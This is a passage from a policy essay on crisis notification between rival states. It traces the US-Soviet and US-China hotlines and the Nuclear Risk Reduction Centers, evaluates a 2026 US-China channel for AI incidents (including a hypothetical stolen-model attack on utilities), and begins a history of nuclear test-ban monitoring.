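A simple model shows what could change the calculation. Let N be the cost of notifying, A the value of the help it brings, q the chance that others will find out anyway, and C the extra cost of being caught. A self-interested government notifies if

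N − A < q(N + C)

Suppose N is 10, A is 2 and C is 5, so the government loses 8 by notifying. Its expected loss from silence is 4.5 if the chance of discovery is 0.3 and 12 if the chance is 0.8, so it notifies only in the second case.

The chance of discovery, q, depends on whether other countries can detect and trace the event. Sweden's filters raised q for everyone with a nuclear reactor. The ruthenium case shows that detection is not enough if the suspect can deny responsibility with few consequences, which in the model means a low C. A reactor accident can send a radioactive cloud over neighbouring countries, but an AI agent that enters a foreign computer system leaves only records that the victim may never check, so q is probably lower for many AI incidents. An AI notification agreement without independent detection might therefore work mainly for incidents that were already public.

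The model treats the government as one person, which can overstate how willing a country is to report. A local official in Wuhan or a plant manager in the Urals may face ruin for reporting bad news, even when the country as a whole would gain.

### What a crisis can and cannot produce

Wilkinson and colleagues compare three crises to find out when a shock leads to lasting international rules. They call the response to the 2007–08 financial crisis interventionist, the response to WannaCry networked and the response to COVID-19 improvised. In their account, the financial crisis did the most to produce such rules because it met four conditions: it hurt all the major economies at once, experts broadly agreed on how it was spreading, capable institutions already existed, and a few authorities could act fast. Governments then turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board and agreed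 on stricter capital rules for banks.

During WannaCry, Britain's recently founded National Cyber Security Centre worked with private companies, partly through informal contacts. An independent researcher registered a web domain that stopped the spread by the first evening. The reforms that followed were mostly within Britain. COVID-19 was a far larger crisis, yet disputes over its origin, distrust of experts and competition for vaccines kept governments from working together.

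The nuclear and disease cases fit their point that crises "rarely create" response channels "from scratch". The IAEA offered a venue and draft guidelines in 1986, and WHO had an unfinished revision of the International Health Regulations in 2003. But the comparison mainly measures whether countries adopted rules afterward, not whether the response saved lives or money.

Chernobyl also fits the four conditions poorly. The harm was very uneven and everyone knew whom to blame, two features that Wilkinson and colleagues associate with failure. Governments still agreed on a convention within months. One likely reason is that the Soviet leadership wanted to restore confidence in nuclear power, and Mikhail Gorbachev called for an international safety regime. Another is that the convention required little of governments. It set rules for future accidents without judging the last one, did not cover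 weapons, and let each government decide when its own accident was serious enough to report.

After an AI crisis, governments would be under similar pressure to accept whatever text they could all sign quickly, and drafts written beforehand would probably set the scope of that text. The 1985 guidelines dealt with releases that cross borders, and so did the treaty a year later. If a prepared AI draft covered only harm already spreading abroad, the final agreement could have the same limit and omit a stolen model or escaped agent that has not yet hurt anyone in another country.

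## Crisis hotlines: Washington-Moscow and Washington-Beijing

A warning is useful only if it reaches someone who will read it and can act on it. The United States has kept an emergency link with Moscow since 1963 and with Beijing since 1998. Soviet leaders used the Moscow link during wars that could have drawn in both superpowers. Chinese leaders have mostly not answered American calls during crises, although their government has signed several agreements on how to handle such calls.

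### From messengers to teleprinters

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and their leaders negotiated by letter. At 4.43 p.m. on 26 October, a messenger delivered a letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to the American embassy in Moscow. The embassy's translation, Khrushchev's *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), is marked 7 p.m., and historians usually say the full text took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington.

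The Soviet embassy in Washington depended on a Western Union messenger to collect its telegrams. The ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled praying that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way (recounted in Ruhl, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). On 28 October Khrushchev announced on the radio that he would withdraw the missiles. Kennedy answered the broadcast before the official text had reached him (Kennedy, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*).

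The United States and the Soviet Union had both proposed a faster link before the Cuban missile crisis. *Hot Line Agreements*, an official history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, traces the idea to disarmament drafts from the spring and summer of 1962. The Soviet draft tied it to a much larger package. In December the United States proposed it as a measure that could be adopted on its own. The two governments signed an agreement on 20 June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August. As with the nuclear notification convention of 1986, the crisis led governments to adopt a measure that was already in their drafts.

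The hotline was a pair of teleprinters, not a telephone. Under the agreement (FAS, *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union*, 1963), each side wrote in its own language and the recipient translated. Each gave the other four sets of printing equipment for its own alphabet, and their embassies delivered the coding tapes. A radio circuit backed up the cable, and operators sent test messages around the clock. Each government had to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader, so a message could arrive even if the leader did not want a conversation.

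### The Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973

The leaders sent nothing of substance over the Washington-Moscow line for almost four years. On 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to write to President Lyndon Johnson. They exchanged 20 messages in six days, according to the *Editorial Note* published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian.

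Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, recalls in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* that American operators asked their colleagues in Moscow how to address Kosygin. Johnson's first message then went out to "Comrade Kosygin", which made the Soviets wonder whether he was mocking them. Thompson also describes a more serious problem, which was that Kosygin took more than eight hours to reply when Johnson suggested a ceasefire with a prompt withdrawal of troops on 6 June. By then the Soviet delegate at the United Nations had accepted a ceasefire without a withdrawal, which was worse for Moscow than Johnson's offer. Although the hotline could deliver a message in minutes, governments still needed time to make decisions and inform their own diplomats.

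The exchange that American officials praised most came on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS Liberty in what Israel called an error. American carriers sent aircraft towards the ship, and Johnson wanted Moscow to know that the aircraft were not joining the war. His message went out at 11.17 a.m. and reached Moscow seven minutes later. By 12.30 he had received Kosygin's reply that Moscow had passed the news to Egypt's president.

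The documents in Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* suggest that the hotline added less than Walt Rostow, Johnson's adviser, implied when he wrote that day that it existed partly for such moments. An American official had telephoned the Soviet embassy with the same news at 10.15, and the fleet's commander had ordered the aircraft back at 10.40. The hotline added a reply from Kosygin himself, so Johnson knew that the explanation had reached the top of the Soviet government.

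On 10 June, Kosygin wrote over the hotline that the Soviet Union would act, by military means if necessary, unless Israel halted its attack on Syria within hours. Johnson had the message 17 minutes after Moscow sent it, according to the times in the Office of the Historian's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*. Because it came in Russian, Thompson could check that the word "military" was in the original. Johnson sent a calm reply to reassure Moscow, but also turned the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean as a warning. According to Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*, the CIA director pointed out that Soviet submarines would report the change of course at once.

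During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained over the hotline on 23 October that Israel was breaking a ceasefire. President Richard Nixon replied 34 minutes after the message arrived, according to the notes to *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973). A more dangerous message came the following evening, apparently through the Soviet embassy and not over the hotline. In it, Brezhnev proposed sending Soviet and American troops to Egypt together and warned that Moscow might otherwise act alone (*Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, 1973).

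The United States responded by raising its nuclear alert level. On 27 October, Nixon explained to Brezhnev that Washington had taken those words seriously (*Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*). Americans had long seen the Soviet conduct as an attempt to undermine their influence, but in *Stumbling Toward Armageddon* (2018) the historian Sergei Radchenko attributes it to poor crisis management. If he is right, this was the kind of misunderstanding the hotline was meant to prevent, and it happened while the line was working.

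### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In 1983 a working group led by US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres that would watch for nuclear incidents day and night, help to manage crises and discuss each side's nuclear doctrine. The 1987 US-Soviet agreement gave the centres the narrower job of exchanging notifications that other treaties required, such as notice of a missile test. They opened in April 1988, one in the US State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) cites CIA reports that Soviet negotiators had insisted on keeping the work strictly nuclear. The centres' work later grew to include conventional forces, chemical weapons and cyber incidents.

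The centres added permanent staff and routine to the leaders' hotline. Duty officers translate each message and send it to the agencies that need it, and every two hours they test the line with a person at the other end. The two governments have agreed the formats in advance, so an officer can send a notice without asking a minister to approve a call. The American centre and its Soviet counterpart exchanged 1,800 messages in the first year. By 1997 the American centre was handling 15,000 a year under about 20 agreements with many countries.

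Staff can also use the centre to send messages that no treaty requires. On 11 September 2001, when the United States put its forces on higher alert after the attacks, the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. The deputy secretary of state used the centre to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia".

Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with January 1995, when Russian radar operators saw a Norwegian research rocket. President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders considered for several minutes whether to activate their nuclear briefcases. Norway had notified the Russian foreign ministry, but the notice never reached the defence ministry. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a notice sent through the Russian centre would have reached it. That is plausible, since the centre was inside the defence ministry, but nobody can test it.

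They also concede that there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented an accidental war. They have better evidence that the link survives bad relations. In 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States sent 1,182 notifications under New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and received 891. Both figures were close to those of earlier years. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, but the link stayed open and both governments said they would keep using it for missile-launch notices. Russian leaders still made nuclear threats, and the centres could only reduce the chance that one side would misread a routine movement during that time.

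### Two lines to Beijing

The United States and China agreed on a telephone line between their presidents in April 1998, after a confrontation near Taiwan in 1996. American officials proposed a military line, the Defense Telephone Link, in the early 2000s, and China agreed to it in February 2008. Video calls followed in 2015.

Either side can request a crisis call on the U.S.-China military line without notice, according to the procedures reproduced by the USC US-China Institute. The line has a reputation for being slow, and Karson and Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that setting up a call takes 48 hours' notice, but that rule applies to ordinary calls. For a crisis call, the other side should reply within 24 hours, and the call should preferably take place within 48 hours of the request. The request must be in writing and name the caller, the person called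 and the reason. If the person called is unavailable, someone else may take the call. The arrangement is voluntary, and the other side may decline the request.

In each of the four best-known crises, American officials tried to reach their Chinese counterparts, though not always on these lines.

| Crisis | American attempt | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| Embassy bombing, 1999 | President Bill Clinton called President Jiang Zemin | Jiang declined for several days, then took a call on 14 May |
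| Aircraft collision, 2001 | The ambassador and other officials called; the presidential line probably stayed unused | No answer for about 12 hours, or 24 by one account |
| Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, 2022 | The defence secretary and the top general tried to make contact | Neither reached his counterpart |
| Balloon, 2023 | The defence secretary called on the military line | The defence minister refused |

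American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, killing three Chinese journalists. Clinton called it an accident. According to the USC US-China Institute's *The Effects on US-China Relations of the Accidental Bombing* (1999), Time reported that Jiang would not take Clinton's calls, and a senior American official complained to Congress about an "inexplicable delay". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account of the two presidents' phone call, *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000), mentions no earlier attempts to call. It says that Clinton had sent Jiang a letter and, earlier on the day of the call, had signed a book of condolence in front of the Chinese ambassador. Jiang told Clinton that he had noticed the renewed apology.

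On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane landed on Hainan with 24 people aboard. Accounts conflict on how the two governments communicated afterward. Karson and Koh write that calls on the presidential hotline went unanswered, whereas Pacific Forum (2022) reports that nobody used that line and that China answered no calls for 24 hours. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, write that the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador.

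Tang (2009), China's foreign minister at the time, describes a quicker response in *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States*. He writes that a senior official, on instructions from the central leadership, hurried to meet the ambassador that same day and delivered a protest. The collision happened at 9.07 a.m., so a meeting 12 hours later would still have been on the same day, and the shorter American estimate and Tang's account may both be correct.

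When US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Karson and Koh note that China never formally suspended the military hotline, but it cancelled several related military talks.

The clearest case of a refused call came in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. US Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin called his Chinese counterpart within hours. The Chinese defence ministry later confirmed that it had refused the call because the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere", according to Fortune (2023).

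The military line has also worked at least once. In autumn 2020 American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack before the US presidential election, and Milley reportedly used the line to assure his counterpart that none was coming. Ruhl points out that other successes may be secret, since governments classify most crisis communications. But the Pentagon has good reason to publicise a refusal that makes China look reckless, so the public record probably makes the Chinese lines look somewhat worse than they are.

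### Why Beijing does not answer

One explanation is that the Chinese system decides slowly. Freeman and McFarland argue that officials below the top have little authority to speak and could be accused of being under foreign influence if they did, so everyone waits for the leadership to settle on a response, which can take days. Tang's memoir supports their argument. He was in France when the collision happened, his ministry took its position from the central leadership, and Jiang put Hu Jintao, then vice-president, in charge only on 4 April. But slow decision-making does not explain the balloon case, in which the defence ministry knew that Austin was calling, declined the call and gave a reason.

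Refusing to talk may also be a signal. A government that takes a call soon after an insult may seem to have accepted the apology or excuse. Silence shows anger and keeps the other side anxious, which may help win concessions. Tang told the American ambassador that the collision was a political matter, not a technical one, and he recalls wanting to increase the pressure on Washington. Freeman and McFarland find a similar view among Chinese strategists, who write about crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain leverage. On this account, Beijing gains most from ignoring a call when the call matters most to Washington.

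A third explanation is that Chinese officials think hotlines encourage the behaviour that causes crises. If American commanders know that a call can smooth over a collision, they may send more planes close to the Chinese coast. Freeman and McFarland compare Beijing's view of the hotlines to seeing them as seatbelts for people who speed. In 2021 a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, Tan Kefei, said that Washington should not claim to want a hotline while it kept "boosting its military presence in the Asia-Pacific" (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). The argument suits Beijing, which wants the flights to stop anyway, but Chinese officials may still believe it.

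Freeman and McFarland cite two Chinese scholars on why the Soviet precedent may not apply to China. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the Soviet Union was roughly America's military equal and China is not, so being as open would be too risky for China. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University thinks Beijing prioritizes secrecy and its ability to retaliate over reassurance.

These explanations can all be partly true, but they point to different remedies. Better procedures might solve the problem if it were only slow decisions, but a faster line would not get China to answer if it withholds answers on purpose. The 2020 call suggests that motive matters a great deal, because China took the call when it was the side that feared an attack. Kosygin wrote first in 1967, and Brezhnev in 1973, because they too wanted something from Washington.

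### What separates the two records

Routine traffic is a popular explanation for the Moscow hotline's better record, and Karson and Koh want any AI channel to carry regular non-emergency messages. The evidence is mixed. The Moscow hotline worked in 1967 although the leaders had hardly used it. Officials regularly use the Chinese military line for ordinary business, according to Pacific Forum, but Austin's call still did not get through. Regular use keeps equipment and staff ready, but a minister can still refuse to talk.

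The Chinese military line has detailed written procedures, so having them doesn't explain the difference between the two records either. But its procedures require a named senior person to agree to a call, which is a political act. The Moscow hotline needed only an operator to receive a text and someone to deliver it, and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers have duty officers whose job is to accept messages. China seems able to work this way when it wants to. It has agreements with Russia on exchanging military data and giving notice of missile launches, Gottemoeller and Zhukov note, though planned notices are much easier than talking in a crisis.

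The biggest difference is probably that Washington and Moscow both wanted their line. Each feared that the other might mistake an accident for an attack, and the Cuban Missile Crisis had shown both how dangerous slow messages could be. Freeman and McFarland conclude that Beijing has tended to treat hotline talks as a way to repair relations after a crisis, rather than as a promise to answer during the next one.

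Better design could still help a little. Ruhl has suggested a text link to Beijing that would let officials acknowledge a message without replying to it, so a junior officer could confirm receipt while leaders decided how to respond. With such a link, Austin could have sent the Chinese defence ministry his account of the balloon the same day, even if the minister still refused to speak to him. Karson and Koh propose housing the new US-China channel for AI incidents in civilian agencies, because China tends to cut military contacts when relations sour.

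## The US-China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, within a week of an American proposal, the United States and China agreed to set up a crisis channel for AI incidents. Alarm about AI had grown that year, but no disaster had forced the two governments to act, so the channel is a fair test of whether rivals can build coordination capacity before a crisis. Almost two months after the agreement, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel.

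### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first met for talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold them. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round under Biden. In November 2024, however, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

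AI returned to the agenda when President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry then announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models from non-state actors (Karson and Koh). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) credited the summit with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework", but the leaders had signed nothing on AI (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

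On 20 September in Manhattan, Bessent proposed to the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. He presented this as a means of communication, not a treaty, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Americans kept their export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although these were what Beijing most wanted to reopen. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade talks, as reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

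The White House announced the agreement late on 25 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, and Beijing confirmed it the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are only a few sentences long.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
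| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use it. The Chinese text, however, keeps the ordinary term. The new name is probably just branding, but it could cause trouble if an American official took it literally. A crude AI program that shut down a power grid would then count as an AI incident in Beijing but not in Washington.

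The two governments may also want different things from the channel. On 28 September, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether the channel reflected the American preference for limited warnings over China's broader multilateral programme. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that the United Nations should remain the main forum for governing AI, the Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

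In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes the alert channel as not yet created. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

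It is unclear whether the separate exchange promised for November took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the governments had still announced no date for it two days before the Shenzhen meeting. On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as due that month. The governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. Neither government appears to have announced a test message or an opening date for the channel, so it probably does not work yet, though officials could have opened it quietly.

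### What the governments have left open

Four practical matters are missing from the public documents:

- Who staffs the channel. Bessent and He led the talks, but neither government has named an agency to run it. When a reporter asked China's foreign ministry on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet, the spokeswoman suggested asking the department in charge and did not say which one that was, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.
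- What a government must report. Bessent's phrase about national security events is the nearest thing to a threshold, and it does not appear in either text.
- How fast. Bessent has spoken of swift notice, without a deadline.
- What the recipient should do, beyond reading the message.

The Chinese negotiators seem to have known about these gaps. One of them told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to settle the details in November. The account's post, which Wallstreetcn republished as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, calls for a shared scale of AI risks and for rules on which incidents to report, how soon and with what information. It also calls for rules on dealing with a government that fails to report.

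### The design from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

The most detailed public answers come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. Karson and Koh of IAPS drafted theirs after the May summit. They would limit the channel to the United States and China, because these two countries lead in advanced AI and a small membership makes agreement easier. The drawback is that a country like Australia would still depend on someone deciding to pass on a warning.

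Notification would be voluntary. Neither government would accept duties that the other could enforce, so neither would have to fear a one-sided bargain. A voluntary channel is easier to agree on, but it barely reduces the incentives to stay silent, which may be why Yuyuan Tantian wants consequences for silence.

The channel would carry technical facts about urgent events. Karson and Koh count only discrete events that endanger life or property and require an urgent, large-scale response, which leaves out slow harms. The Medicare breach would not have qualified, since it called for no such response. The narrow scope is meant to keep arguments about AI policy, espionage and blame out of the channel. Karson and Koh would also exclude attacks clearly attributed to a state, which would be handled elsewhere. That exclusion is hard to apply at the start of a crisis, because both governments are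 often still trying to find out whether a state is behind the attack.

Karson and Koh would have the State Department run the American side of the channel, because Beijing tends to cut military contacts. The department already hosts the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, and it would get technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main contact with AI developers. The Chinese foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's leading AI regulator. The regulator employs people who understand the technology and is close to the top leadership, so a warning could reach experts without first going up through the political hierarchy.

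Using civilians also carries a risk, because a warning about an AI attack on a power grid could stall in a foreign ministry, as Norway's rocket notice did in Moscow in 1995. Karson and Koh note that the American nuclear centre has a military officer as deputy director, and an AI channel could do the same without moving into a defence ministry.

Karson and Koh also want routine exchanges between emergencies, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, agree that the two governments need to talk regularly. These exchanges may matter more than the alerts at first, because a government can pass on only what it knows, and Karson and Koh concede that both countries' domestic systems for reporting AI incidents are underdeveloped. They would start building the channel anyway, because it will take time to set up and waiting for mature domestic systems could take too long.

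### The maritime agreement as a model

A second IAPS paper, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, proposes a broader design. A standing body with a coordinating group and several subgroups would include technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists from both military and civilian agencies. It would write shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange information regularly, draw up notification procedures and review incidents afterward. Shared definitions come first because a prompt message will not help much if Washington classifies an event as a malfunction and Beijing classifies it as an attack. The reviews would let each side ask why the other acted as it did, and correct the procedures before the next incident.

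Godek and Elmgren take the format from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998. The American and Chinese defence ministries signed it after several tense encounters at sea, and it commits them to regular meetings about the safety of their ships and aircraft. Unlike the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, it contains no rules for how captains or pilots should behave. The ministries added rules for encounters only in 2014, and officials have since used the meetings to review how well crews follow them. Godek and Elmgren conclude that the two countries can sustain such talks if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit.

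The agreement's record supports a modest version of this. It did not prevent the 2001 collision near Hainan, and the special meeting on how to avoid another took place that September, five months later. Chinese officers stayed away from a December 2020 meeting because of a dispute over the agenda. Beijing cancelled the talks after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, and they resumed in April 2024. The maritime talks have lasted more than 25 years by stopping during disputes and resuming afterward. Such interruptions are acceptable for writing definitions and reviewing old incidents, which can wait a year, but not for sending alerts. If the AI channel depends on the dialogue, a Chinese decision to suspend the talks could also close the emergency line. Separate agreements, with duty officers told to keep accepting messages while talks are suspended, would reduce that risk.

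### A stolen model attacks both countries

Suppose a criminal group steals the weights of an unreleased American model and runs copies of it on rented servers in several countries. The copies break into the control systems of a water utility in Ohio and a power company in Guangdong. The laboratory recognises its model in the Ohio utility's logs and calls CAISI, which finds Chinese addresses among the targets. A State Department officer then has to write to Beijing.

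| The first message says | Use to the Chinese side | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen American model is attacking infrastructure in both countries | Explains failures that engineers may already be seeing | A cover story prepared for an American attack |
| The US government did not order this | A reason to hold back from retaliation | What any attacker would write |
| The addresses of the servers, and digital fingerprints of the programs running on them | Engineers can check their own logs and block the traffic | A trick to make China cut off servers it needs |
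| Please confirm receipt; the next update will come in two hours | Tells officials when to expect news | An attempt to gain time |

The officer would leave out any unrepaired flaw in the Ohio utility and how the thieves got the weights, since others could repeat the theft. The message would also omit the names of suspects and the intelligence that pointed to them. It should not ask which Chinese systems have failed, because an attacker would want that information to judge the damage.

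Some of these omissions will hurt the recipient. Chinese engineers would want to know which software flaws the model exploits so they can protect other power companies, but American utilities may run the same software. As a compromise, Washington could immediately send instructions for blocking the attack, then describe the flaws after American utilities have repaired them. Chinese officials may also wonder how Washington knew about Guangdong. If the message doesn't explain that the addresses came from the criminals' servers, they could conclude that American spies were already inside the power company.

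Such suspicion is easy to imagine because both countries have already treated warnings about AI as tricks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called an American executive's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States.

### How an alert could make things worse

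A message that an attacker could send just as easily should not change anyone's mind. Suppose Chinese analysts think there is a 20 per cent chance that the Guangdong attack is a deliberate American operation. A bare denial should leave the figure where it is. Evidence that they can check is more persuasive, since an attacker would be reluctant to give away its own servers and programs. Say an innocent US government would send such evidence nine times in ten and a guilty one three times in ten. On receiving it, the analysts should lower their estimate to

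(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 8 per cent.

If no message comes, the same assumptions push the estimate up to

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 64 per cent.

Without a channel, the analysts would not have expected a message and would have inferred little from not receiving one. A drawback of building the channel is therefore that it makes silence more alarming.

The harm is smaller if each side knows how late the other's government tends to hear about incidents. OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover and write up the Medicare breach, so an innocent government may well have nothing to report. If the analysts thought an innocent Washington would send a message only four times in ten, silence would raise their estimate of its guilt from 20 to only 23 per cent. The analysts could learn about these delays before a crisis through routine exchanges about domestic reporting.

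A government that receives a false alert may disconnect networks or put its cyber forces on alert, and the sender may mistake those precautions for preparations to attack. After several false alarms, the recipient may also stop reading alerts carefully. A high threshold for urgent messages, a stated level of confidence, and a standard form for withdrawing an alert would help. But a higher threshold also delays warnings, and no threshold avoids both false alerts and late warnings.

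A government could also use the channel to lie. It might invent a runaway model to see how quickly its rival reacts, or to get the rival to shut down data centres. Because a voluntary channel does not oblige the recipient to act, Chinese officials who received a warning could check the evidence first. A government caught lying could no longer rely on its warnings being believed when it needed them to be. That should deter lies told for small gains, but not a government that had already decided to attack.

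Honest alerts can expose weaknesses too. A recipient who is warned of a theft learns that a powerful model is loose and might be found. The White House has reason to worry about this, since Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, EconoTimes reports. That would protect secrets in ordinary cases, but a warning about stolen weights is sensitive however little it contains. The sender loses less by giving a warning in the Guangdong case, because Chinese investigators would probably find traces of the model themselves.

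### Do the talks buy time for a rival?

Some American sceptics object to the diplomacy more than to the channel. They argue that China is behind in AI and gains from anything that delays American pressure while it catches up. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports part of this view. It describes the trade-war truce as buying China time, and Beijing as keen to prevent new tariffs and export controls. Beijing might also ask for concessions in return for keeping the channel open, as it has with earlier arrangements.

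The channel gives China little time to catch up, because it doesn't limit what American laboratories may build or how fast. The fear is presumably that Washington will hold back some other measure to protect the talks. So far there is little sign of that on chips. The United States excluded chip controls from the September talks, and BigGo Finance reports that it tightened restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen summit, which went ahead anyway. The restrictions might have been even tougher without the talks, but nobody outside the government can check.

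Karson and Koh respond to the worry about concessions by arguing that neither side can use the channel as leverage if both think they need it. They see signs of shared concern. In the United States, Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model appears to have changed the administration's approach to AI risk and led to an executive order on oversight. China's 2025 emergency response plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has warned about technology escaping control.

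I find this reply only partly convincing. Both governments can fear AI incidents and still disagree about a specific one, and after the balloon incident in 2023 Beijing turned down a call that Washington badly wanted to make. They also have to weigh that fear against everything else they are bargaining over. Officials negotiated the channel within the trade talks, so it could shut down before anyone has used it if the trade truce collapses. The truce expires in January 2027 unless the governments extend it. Moving the work to agencies outside the trade talks would require almost no resources and would remove one of the easier ways for Beijing to use the channel as leverage.

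## Test-ban monitoring developed twenty years before the treaty

A crisis channel carries only what governments choose to report, so states need another way to verify that a rival is keeping an agreement. The nuclear test ban is the best-documented case of states developing verification before they had a treaty to verify. In 1976, scientists from both sides of the Cold War began designing a worldwide network to detect underground explosions. Governments did not start negotiating the treaty that now relies on it until 1994.

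### The network proposed in 1958

By the mid-1950s, fallout from tests in the atmosphere had made many people want a ban. In July 1958 scientists from eight countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Geneva as the Conference of Experts to work out whether anyone could police one. They agreed that tests in the air or the sea would be easy to detect. Underground tests were harder, and the experts had data from only one fully contained nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada the year before. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.)

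The Soviet delegation wanted 100 to 110 monitoring posts, as Richards and Zavales (1996) recount in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*. Two American physicists calculated that a network able to identify 90 per cent of events as strong as a one-kiloton explosion would need about 650 posts. The experts settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 land posts and ten ships. They expected this network to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more, leaving 20 to 100 unexplained events a year for inspectors to visit.

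The United States revised these estimates in less than five months. It carried out more underground tests in October 1958, a series called Hardtack II, and in January its negotiators told the Soviets that the network would reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like five-kiloton explosions, 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that a country could hide a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, which would weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300.

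Romney's correction was itself badly wrong. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the number of such earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China was close to zero. He had overestimated how many earthquakes there were and underestimated how sensitive the network would be. He had also converted magnitude into explosive yield with a formula based on very few tests:

m = 3.9 + ⅔ log₁₀ Y

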